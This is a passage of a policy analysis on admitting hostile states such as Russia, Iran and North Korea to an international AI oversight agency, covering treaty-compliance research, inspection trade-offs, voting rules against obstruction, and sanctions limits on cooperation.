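The treaty stopped two states from building the weapon, since 20 would have built it without the treaty and 18 do with it. Comparing members with outsiders makes the effect look much larger, because 77 of 80 members comply (96 per cent) while only 5 of 20 outsiders go without the weapon (25 per cent), a difference of 71 percentage points.

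An outside observer can see which states joined the treaty and which built the weapon, but not which wanted it. The same record would also be possible if only 25 states were uninterested in the weapon, 20 of them treaty members. In that case, the treaty would have stopped 57 programmes. Compliance rates would be the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine which is true.

The example also shows why an average can mislead the founders of an AI agency. The treaty changed the behaviour of 2.5 per cent of all members but 40 per cent of those that joined reluctantly, and a hostile state that joins will probably do so reluctantly.

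### Why states obey easy treaties

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law argued that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and that most violations come from unclear wording, lack of means or unexpected events. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They compared the scholars' argument to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes, since an orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches to easier music.

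They called the missing measure "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each punishes cheating by suspending the agreement for a time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 per cent cut needs a punishment lasting two periods, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the link between depth and punishment holds wherever each side gains by cheating while the other complies.

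American arms agreements from the Cold War fit this account fairly well. The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides already planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more of its members, and they broke it more often. A Japanese and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent bigger than their governments had announced.

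An AI treaty could get an excellent compliance record in the same way. If it banned training runs larger than any in 2025, Russia, Iran and North Korea would all comply today, because none of them has enough chips to break it.

### Do treaties screen or constrain?

The best-known statistical dispute over whether treaties restrain states or mainly attract willing ones concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for trade and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that, other measured conditions being equal, accepting Article VIII made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions.

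*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (Von Stein, 2005) reanalysed her data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 per cent. But most of the improvement came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall about four years before signing, from 70 per cent to 31 per cent. The Fund encouraged this order, since it usually urged countries to sign only after they had lifted most of their restrictions.

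Controlling for growth, reserves and so on does not solve the problem if governments also differ in ways that nobody measured, such as their commitment to open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated one equation for signing and separate equations for the later behaviour of signatories and non-signatories:

tendency to sign = measured factors + μ

tendency to restrict = measured factors + ε

Here μ stands for the unmeasured influences on whether a government signs, and ε for those on whether it imposes restrictions. If the governments most eager to sign (high μ) are also the least inclined to restrict (low ε), an ordinary regression overstates the treaty's effect. Among signatories, she estimated a correlation of −0.53 between μ and ε. After correcting for it, she found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and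 by almost nothing later. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening, because the effort needed to qualify keeps out governments that don't intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that plans to sign may improve its policies beforehand because of the treaty, in which case the early improvement is partly an effect of the treaty. Simmons and Hopkins also found technical faults in von Stein's method. Removing her correction for unmeasured factors while keeping her other choices raised the estimate only from 12.9 to 16.4 points, so most of the gap between the two results came from other differences, chiefly how each model handled time.

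They then matched countries that signed with countries that did not, using past restrictions, wealth, trade, democracy and signs of a general wish to liberalise.

| Estimate | Reduction in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Raw difference between signatories and non-signatories | 50 |
| Simmons in 2000 | Up to 27 |
| Von Stein | 13 at first, then close to 0 |
| Simmons and Hopkins, year after signing | 24 (95 per cent interval: 4 to 43) |

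Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger argument about method, but the interval around their estimate is so wide that it includes von Stein's estimate of 13 points. Matching also cannot remove differences that nobody measured. Even Simmons and Hopkins's estimate is only about half the raw difference.

Treaties may also restrain states more easily on money than on security. A review of 224 treaty studies concluded that treaties "have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", according to *Do international treaties work?*, Nautilus' interview with one of the researchers. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, where markets can punish a government that breaks its word.

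If von Stein is even partly right, a demanding entry test for an AI agency would let other governments infer that members intend to comply, but it would keep out the states whose data centres those governments most want to inspect. If the agency instead admits states in order to monitor them, membership is no longer evidence that they intend to comply.

### Did the NPT reduce the number of weapons programmes?

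Thirteen statistical studies had tested the NPT's effect on proliferation by 2016. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

The most careful of these attempts is *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then compared country-years (one country in one year) that looked alike except that one country had joined and the other had not. The estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

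CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that it settles the matter. Few countries have ever built a bomb, so reclassifying two or three cases can change a result. Weapons programmes are also secret, and researchers disagree about when some of them started and stopped. The hardest problem is that a government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide it, so researchers cannot observe the factor they most need to match on. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their finding, but a secret wish for nuclear weapons could well have one.

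The CSIS article describes three kinds of member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but joined under pressure or for the benefits, and were then hindered by inspections and the threat of sanctions. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it. North Korea looks like a reluctant member, since it joined at the Soviet Union's urging while hoping for Soviet reactors. Iran ratified the treaty under the Shah in 1970, nine years before the revolution. The current government, which is debating whether to leave, inherited that membership, so the idea that mainly willing states join explains little in its case.

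### Inspections that reveal too much

States may stay out of treaties because they fear the inspectors, not only because they want to cheat. Arms control is rare even though building weapons is expensive for everyone. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms control because of a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but they may also reveal weaknesses in its defences that the other side could exploit in an attack.

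In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can hold only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded, S is the most the state could lose if the deal collapsed, G is its gain from having the new weapon, and k is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain.

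Take invented values of S = 10, G = 50 and k = 1. Monitoring must catch at least one attempt in three if secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, and seven in eight if the chance is 20 per cent. A state that can arm quickly therefore has to accept much closer inspection.

The model also limits how much inspection a deal can include, because a monitoring state that learns too much would rather attack than keep the deal. Suppose that in this example the danger begins once monitoring catches more than 60 per cent of attempts. A deal is then possible in the slower case, which requires catching 33 per cent, but no promise of good behaviour would make one possible in the faster case, which requires 88 per cent.

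The trade-off is worse for items that are small, quickly built or dual-use, because they need more intrusive inspection, and AI models are all three. It is also worse for secretive governments, which have more to lose from an inspection, especially if the sites belong to the army or the security services.

A state may also resist inspections to hide how weak it is. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would show that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Britain did accept limits on large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections. Russia might likewise let satellites photograph its data centres but refuse to show inspectors how many of the chips still work.

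Better inspection methods can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised they could not accept such inspections either. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower ones, including a sensor at one missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. An AI agency would need a similar device that reports whether a group of chips has carried out a banned training run and reveals nothing else about the chips' work.

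Downs and colleagues would credit that treaty more to changes within the Soviet Union, whose leaders wanted to end the arms race. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that the Soviet leadership came to see its military's objections as a cover for waste and incompetence. The new inspection methods and the new leadership arrived at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

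### A government that fears overthrow

Iraq is an extreme example of the trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting a regime's security. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also where he lived. They wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also ran his personal protection. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that an inspection request could pose to the regime.

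American officials mostly took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Other accounts say that he wanted Iran to believe he still had some. He could have had that motive and also feared for his own safety, but the obstruction was concentrated at sites connected with his security, as Coe and Vaynman's explanation would predict.

Data centres could create the same difficulty in Iran. The country's security agencies already use facial recognition, and a government that fears an uprising may monitor its opponents on the same machines it uses to train models. Logs that prove no banned training run took place could also show whom the police are watching.

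In theory, a neutral inspectorate can protect a state's secrets by reporting only whether the state complies. But the state has to trust the inspectorate, and Iran already says it does not trust the IAEA to keep its secrets. A government's refusal to join an AI agency would therefore be weak evidence that it planned to cheat, since it might have little to hide except the secrets that keep it in power.

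### What averages can say about three states

Statistical studies work by comparing similar countries, and Russia, Iran and North Korea have few close counterparts. Even in their study of the IMF, Simmons and Hopkins could find good matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they studied, because most non-signatories were too different. No country that stayed out of the NPT is similar enough to North Korea to serve as a comparison.

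An average also doesn't show how an effect varies between countries. The gap of 5.5 percentage points that Fuhrmann and Lupu found could mean that the NPT slightly discouraged many governments, or that it stopped a few determined ones and had no effect on the rest. The gap is even compatible with harm in particular cases, if some members used the treaty as cover. The founders of an AI agency care most about those cases, which an average doesn't describe.

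Given these studies, a high compliance rate does not show that admitting Iran would restrain it. North Korea's bomb does not show that membership is useless either, since a treaty can lower a risk without removing it. Better evidence about a particular state comes from what its government was doing before it joined, what it stopped or hid afterwards, and what else changed at the time.

### Changed intentions, slower progress and earlier discovery

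Membership can persuade a government to give up a weapons programme. It can also slow the programme down or help outsiders discover it sooner. Studies that count how many states pursued a weapon mainly measure the first of these effects.

A government that will build a weapon whatever it signs might need five years to do so openly, but seven under inspection, because it would have to use smaller sites and buy through intermediaries. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the programme each year, the two extra years raise their chance of discovering it before the weapon is finished from 67 to 79 per cent. A study that recorded only whether the state had started a programme would find that membership had no effect.

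Inspections can also distort the count, because they expose programmes in member states that would have stayed secret elsewhere. This makes members look worse by comparison. But if members learn to hide their work better than outsiders do, the count makes them look better than they are.

Of membership's possible effects, a change in a hostile state's intentions is the hardest to demonstrate. Syria went on using poison gas after it joined the chemical weapons treaty. Iran's suspected nuclear weapons programme seems to have ended in 2003, soon after inspectors began asking questions, but the United States also invaded neighbouring Iraq that year, which may have been the reason.

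The evidence is better that membership **slows a state's progress**. Syria lost about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, regardless of what its government still wanted. A state hiding AI work from inspectors might have to spread its chips over several small buildings, which would slow large training runs because the chips would have to exchange data between sites. Inspections would delay a state much less if it downloaded a finished model.

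The clearest example of **earlier discovery** is North Korea, where laboratory samples contradicted the government's declaration within months. Discovery does not depend on a government's good faith, so the selection problem does not apply. The trade-off between transparency and security still limits it, because a government that expects discovery to bring an attack will try to keep inspectors out.

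Discovering a violation also does little to restrain a state if nobody acts on it. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to overlook violations of an agreement to protect it, and doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical. Iran offers some support for the first claim, since the IAEA's Board waited about two and a half years after the discoveries of 2003 to report the country to the Security Council. But the delay also had a benefit, because Iran suspended enrichment for much of that time while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

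## How can a hostile member obstruct an agency, and which rules limit the damage?

Even when inspectors find a violation, the violator and its allies may be able to stop the agency from acting on it. The voting rules mostly determine how easily they can do this. Under a consensus rule, a hostile member can block a decision alone by objecting.

### Blocking decisions by withholding consent

The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps common lists of arms and dual-use goods that need an export licence. Its 42 members, including Russia, adopt additions at a yearly plenary only if none of them objects, and each government then puts the new list into its own law. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has vetoed several additions, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. It also seems to be keeping new members out. Montenegro's government says it meets all the conditions for joining but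 Russia has been obstructing admissions "for some time", according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

The Wassenaar Arrangement still operates despite the veto. SIPRI notes that the members continue to agree on small updates to the lists, and the arrangement reported that its 2025 plenary revised the guidelines for companies' compliance programmes.

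The other members have also got round Russia by adopting the blocked controls separately. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment, and offered easier licensing to countries that did the same. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom introduced national controls too. The EU then expanded its common list to include items that its members had promised to control but Wassenaar had not adopted, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*. But national rules can differ, so a buyer who cannot get a licence in one country may find a seller in another.

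At a US–EU meeting in January 2024, officials discussed excluding Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carrying on without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to the export-control trade publication WorldECR (2024).

A veto would be harder to bypass in an AI agency than in export controls. Governments can tighten their own export laws without asking Russia, but they can give inspectors new powers inside Russia only if Russia agrees or the treaty already allows it.

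The Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members limit exports of missiles and large drones, also includes Russia and decides by consensus. SIPRI counts it among the groups whose work the war in Ukraine has disrupted, but the vetoes SIPRI describes were in the Wassenaar Arrangement, so the evidence of obstruction in the missile group is weaker. Russia's membership is also awkward because the group exists to slow the spread of missiles, and Russia has been firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine.

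Blocked updates would do more harm in AI than in most fields, because the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. If it fell by two-thirds a year, as assumed earlier for Yandex's supercomputer, and a member blocked any lowering of the agency's limit on training runs for four years, developers could then legally train a model that originally needed 81 times the limit.

### The autonomous weapons talks of November 2026

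A member can also hold up an organisation by contesting procedural matters such as the agenda or the list of speakers. Russia did this in Geneva in November 2026, at meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms, and its 128 parties decide by consensus.

For more than a decade, the parties have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft.

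The trouble in 2026 began on 12 and 13 November, when two routine meetings on mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions ended without adopting their agendas. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), Russia would accept the agendas only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and avoided politics. Russia also wanted the whole slot to end if any party complained that an observer had broken these conditions. Its target was the European Union, which attends as an observer and has often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say.

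On 16 November Russia also blocked the main conference's agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts that the delegates got round this by meeting informally all week, without the observers. Russia could not have held up an agenda alone in the OPCW, where procedural questions need only a simple majority.

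The dispute then moved to the text. Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the next few days:

| Time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to spell out existing law |
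| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version, and the experts will report back in 2028. Løvold blames Russia for the final changes and says its delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept negotiations. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him. The conference's president, Julian Thöni, said only that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result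 a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Russia was not the only obstacle. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc cites two EU diplomats who said that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The majority might have failed even if Russia had not taken part.

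Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where decisions do not need consensus. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But its resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it.

The nuclear test ban shows the limits of taking a blocked treaty to the General Assembly. In 1996 India blocked the finished text in the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva that works by consensus. The General Assembly adopted the treaty a month later by 158 votes to 3. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because 44 named countries, including India, must ratify it first.

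### Withholding money

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the UN's peacekeeping operation in the Congo, which they considered illegal. Under the UN Charter, a member that owes two years' dues loses its vote in the General Assembly. The Soviet Union owed that much by the end of 1964, and the United States demanded that the Assembly apply the rule. Other members feared that the Soviet Union would walk out, so the Assembly avoided voting for almost the whole session. The United States dropped its demand in August 1965.

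A hostile member can obstruct an agency by withholding its dues. The IAEA's statute and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which set up the OPCW, discourage this by suspending a member's vote once it owes two years' dues. Russia, Iran and North Korea could do little damage this way to an AI agency that based its dues on the UN's scale, as the IAEA and the OPCW do. On the scale for 2025 to 2027, Russia pays about 2 per cent, Iran less than half of one per cent and North Korea almost nothing, while the United States pays 22 per cent. The agency would lose less than 3 per cent of its income if Russia, Iran and North Korea all stopped paying.

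A hostile member could do far more damage by blocking the whole budget, which it can do alone if the budget needs consensus. The IAEA's Board decides on the budget by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, so Russia could not block it without many allies.

### The appointment of Alexey Ferapontov

A government can also try to place its own officials in an agency's secretariat. On 16 November 2026 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the 35 Board members a note about several senior posts. He proposed Alexey Ferapontov, deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator Rostekhnadzor, as deputy director general in charge of the Department of Nuclear Energy. He also proposed an American to run the Department of Management, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026).

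Ferapontov is to succeed another Russian, Mikhail Chudakov, who once held senior positions at Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. The IAEA suspended Chudakov in September over a book he had published under a pseudonym, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. The suspension was largely unrelated to the long-standing questions about Russian influence, according to Digges (2026), in *IAEA suspends senior Russian official*.

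Ukraine objects to Ferapontov's appointment because of his role at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russia has occupied since March 2022. The plant belongs to Ukraine, but Rostekhnadzor has issued Russian operating licences for three of its six reactors (Digges, 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). Ukraine imposed sanctions on Ferapontov in February 2023 for helping to bring the plant under Russian control, and he visited it in April 2024. Ukraine's foreign ministry said it objected to this record, not his citizenship (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine protests IAEA Chief Grossi’s plan to appoint Russian official as deputy*). Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha called the appointment "categorically unacceptable".

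Grossi defended his choice at a news conference on 18 November, saying he was appointing a well-known expert for his technical abilities and "not appointing a country". Ten days later, Russian and Ukrainian media quoted him as telling the BBC that international officials must act independently of their governments and that a Russian had held the post before.

By then Grossi had approved the appointment, according to Roman Ustinov, a Russian diplomat in Vienna. Ustinov expects Ferapontov to arrive in early 2027. According to Vesti, he also told the news agency TASS that every head of the department since the IAEA was founded had come from the Soviet Union or Russia. On 24 November Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the decision, and an EU spokesperson said the EU regretted it.

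Ukraine objects to what this particular official did at a plant that the IAEA's own Board has repeatedly told Russia to return. Grossi mostly answers a different charge, that he should not appoint Russians at all. He is right that such a rule would punish individuals for their passports. Sybiha also pointed out that Grossi is running for UN Secretary-General. Russia can veto any candidate in the Security Council, which gives Grossi a reason not to offend it, though this does not prove he made a bargain.

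The direct harm to inspections is probably small. The Department of Nuclear Energy helps countries plan reactors and manage fuel and waste, while a separate department carries out safeguards. The commercial conflict of interest is more serious, since Rosatom sells reactors to some of the countries the department advises.

The IAEA's members could not easily stop the appointment, because the Director General chooses the staff. An AI agency could require its governing council to confirm senior officials by majority vote. It could also bar candidates who had personally helped a government break the agency's rules or seize facilities under the agency's supervision.

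### Gathering intelligence from inside

A job at an international organisation can give a spy cover even if the organisation has no secrets worth stealing. In May 1978 the FBI arrested Valdik Enger and Rudolf Chernyayev, two Soviet employees of the UN in New York, as they collected US Navy secrets from an officer who was secretly working with American investigators. A court convicted both of espionage. Their UN jobs gave them a reason to live in the United States, and the country that hosts an AI agency would run the same risk.

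A hostile member may also target the agency's files. In June 2025 Grossi said that Iran had held confidential IAEA documents some years earlier. Press reports in 2022, based on files Israel had taken from an archive in Tehran, said Iranian officials had used such documents to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. Nobody has publicly established how Iran obtained them, and it may not have needed a seat or a staff member at the IAEA. In 2018, for example, Russia tried to break into the OPCW's network from a car park.

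The safest rule is for the agency to collect less information. Inspectors can check a training run without taking a copy of the trained model or its code. The agency can also keep the files on each country separate, record who opens them, and bar officials from seeing the file on their own government.

Limiting what the council sees is harder, because its members have to vote on the evidence. When the IAEA's Board looked at satellite images of North Korea in 1993, every member learned something about what American satellites could see. If Russia sat on an AI agency's council, other governments might stop supplying intelligence. The council could let a small group of vetted experts examine the material and report whether it supports the accusation. But the other members would then have to trust a conclusion they could not check, and the accused government would point this out.

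### How many votes it takes in a 35-seat council

With 35 seats, as on the IAEA's Board, the usual decision rules work out as follows:

| Decision rule | Votes needed to pass | Members needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No objection from any of the 35 | 1 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 | 12 |
| Simple majority of all members | 18 | 18 |

Under the last two rules, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Many organisations count only the votes cast for and against, which makes blocking harder. The IAEA's Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those votes. Its four main votes on Iran's non-compliance show how much this matters:

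| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Two-thirds of votes cast | Two-thirds of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Passes | Fails by 2 |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Passes | Fails by 5 |
| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Passes | Fails by 1 |

All four resolutions passed under the actual rule, but a consensus rule would have blocked them all. A two-thirds rule would have passed all four if it ignored abstentions, but only one if it required two-thirds of all members. These hypothetical outcomes are uncertain, because some governments might have voted differently if their abstention had been decisive. Still, the table shows that the founders of an AI agency should pay as much attention to how the rules treat abstentions as to the size of the majority.

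A majority can put a violation on record and authorise a response without the violator's permission, but it cannot force the state to obey. Iran lost all four votes and still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites.

### Elected seats and suspension of rights

A council with elected seats lets members keep a hostile state out of daily decisions without expelling it, as OPCW members have done with Russia. The IAEA cannot do this as easily because it reserves 13 of its Board seats for states with advanced nuclear technology, and Russia qualifies. If an AI agency reserved seats for the countries with the most compute, the United States and China would get them, but Russia would have to stand for election.

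Suspending a member's rights would change little on paper in a 35-seat council that votes by majority, since the remaining 34 members would still need 18 votes. Suspension would matter much more under a consensus rule, but the member could veto its own suspension.

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe normally worked by consensus, but it had agreed that it could act against a member without that member's consent if the member grossly violated its commitments. In July 1992 it used this "consensus minus one" rule to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. The rule works only against an isolated government, so if Russia and Iran both belonged to an AI agency that used this rule, each could block action against the other.

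### Inspections that go ahead unless a large majority stops them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspection does not need the usual vote of approval. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision.

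Under the treaty banning nuclear tests, an on-site inspection would need at least 30 votes in favour from a council of 51, so 22 members could block it by abstaining.

In a 35-seat AI council, an accuser would need 24 votes if an inspection required approval by two-thirds of all members. Under the chemical weapons rule, opponents would need 27 votes to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine members did not vote to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both had seats, they would count towards the nine, and the accuser would need only seven others.

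Yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. One reason is that the inspectors might find nothing, and the accused government could then present the result as proof of innocence. The accuser also has to name a site, which may reveal an intelligence source, and the inspected state can keep inspectors out of that site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. That is enough time to move a small quantity of chemicals, and it would be more than enough to erase a hard disk.

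Governments also worry that demanding an inspection may soon bring a retaliatory demand to open their own military laboratories. They have also had less confrontational options, such as asking for an explanation in private or, as in Syria, relying on missions that worked with the government's consent. The longer states go without demanding an inspection, the more hostile the first demand will look.

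An AI agency could avoid part of this problem by making short-notice visits routine. If it drew a few sites at random each year from every member's list of data centres, no government would have to accuse another, and a visit would not imply suspicion. Random visits would still miss undeclared sites, so the agency would also need something like the challenge inspection. Members would be more likely to request one if the inspected country had to admit inspectors within hours, but each member would have to accept the same deadline for inspections on its own territory.

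### One state's monitoring against everyone's losses

The benefit of admitting a hostile state comes from inspecting that one state, but obstruction affects all the agency's work for every member. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the voting rule can determine whether the benefit exceeds the harm.

Suppose that an agency has 50 members before it admits a hostile state. It takes 20 decisions a year, each worth 1 point to each of the 50, so a blocked decision costs 50 points. Inspections of the hostile state would be worth 60 points a year to the 50 members together. Once admitted, it has a seat on the 35-member council and tries to block five decisions a year that would otherwise pass. Then

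net yearly gain = 60 − (5 × 50 × *p*)

where *p* is the chance that an attempt to block succeeds. Under consensus, *p* is 1. Under a two-thirds rule that counts all members, the hostile state needs 11 of the other 34 council members to join it, and under a simple majority it needs 17. The table shows the results if each of the 34 independently sides with it one time in five, or one time in three.

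| Decision rule | *p*, one in five | Net gain | *p*, one in three | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 100% | −190 | 100% | −190 |
| Two-thirds of all members | 6.2% | +44 | 61% | −93 |
| Simple majority of all members | 0.01% | +60 | 3.3% | +52 |

Admitting a hostile state does more harm than good if the agency decides by consensus. If it decides by simple majority, admission is worthwhile whether the state is isolated or has many allies. Under a two-thirds rule, admission is worthwhile only if the state is isolated.

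Real governments do not vote independently. Under the two-thirds rule, 12 members who always vote together could stop every decision, while a hostile state with only three loyal partners could stop none. The 60 points also depend on inspectors getting access. If the new member signs the treaty and then refuses access, admitting it brings only losses, though these are small under majority voting.

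The size of the state's AI industry also matters. If inspections were worth 300 points instead of 60, admitting the state would bring a net gain of 50 even under consensus. Founders could therefore accept a Chinese veto to get inspectors into China's data centres but refuse a Russian veto, because Russia has far less compute.

### When allies obstruct, and when the losers leave

Rules against obstruction should cover every member, because states that are not hostile can obstruct too. The United States helped to found the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system was designed to be hard to block. Members must accept a ruling unless every one of them, including the winner, objects. But appointing judges to the appeals court still takes ordinary consensus. From 2017 the United States refused to approve new judges, complaining that the court had exceeded its powers. By December 2019 too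 few judges were left to hear new appeals. A government that loses a case can now prevent the ruling from becoming final by appealing to a court that cannot sit. An AI agency with excellent inspection rules could still stop working if one member could block the appointment of its inspectors.

The main objection to majority voting is that powerful states may leave when they lose. In September 1982 the IAEA's General Conference voted 41 to 39 to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation, a year after Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The United States walked out, suspended its participation and withheld its dues. It returned in 1983, after the Director General confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019, after members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal to resume commercial whaling, and has not rejoined.

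A departure of this kind could easily do more harm than obstruction. In the invented example, suppose the other members would lose 600 points a year if a leading AI power left. If majority voting raised the chance of that by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be 60 points a year, as much as the entire gain from monitoring the hostile state.

One compromise is to let a member that loses a vote opt out of the new rule, as the International Whaling Commission does. Norway opted out of the commission's ban on commercial whaling and still hunts whales commercially. An opt-out would keep an AI agency from deadlocking or losing members, but the states most likely to opt out of a limit would be the ones it was meant to restrain.

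Another rule would require a majority of all members, including countries that together have most of the world's compute. The United States has about 72 per cent, so it would have a veto, and the founders could set the threshold so that China had one too. Russia, Iran and North Korea would have no veto of their own. But a country can also use its veto to protect its friends, as Russia did in 2024 when it ended the UN's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. If China had a veto, it could protect any of the three in the same way.

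## What technology and money may an agency give a sanctioned member?

Most proposals for an AI agency offer members something in return for inspections, such as access to advanced models, training for their scientists or, in Belfield's scheme, chips. Sanctions forbid giving much of this to Russia, Iran and North Korea. The founders could not avoid UN sanctions by writing an exception into the agency's treaty, because under the UN Charter a state's duty to carry out Security Council decisions overrides its obligations under other treaties. National sanctions are easier to change, but only the government that imposed them can do so.

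### What the UN resolutions allow

Security Council resolutions are mostly addressed to states, but they also affect the organisations that states run. The UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions through the international agencies they belong to, as the IAEA's *Cooperation between the Islamic Republic of Iran and the Agency* (2007) notes when working out what help Iran could still receive. The same would apply to an AI agency, even one outside the UN.

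The rules for North Korea are the strictest. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321* (2016) requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with anyone who represents the North Korean government or is officially sponsored by it, except for medical exchanges. Cooperation in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing may proceed only with approval from the Council's North Korea committee, where any of the fifteen Council members can object. In other fields, a state may go ahead if it decides that the activity will not help North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the committee in advance.

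The resolution does not mention AI. A project to forecast rice harvests could probably take the easier route, so China or Russia could approve it alone. But if an international agency did the work, it is unclear which state would have to approve it. Training North Korean engineers would be riskier. The EU's version of the rules, published by the legal database Better Regulation, bars specialised teaching that would help the weapons programmes, including in "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences".

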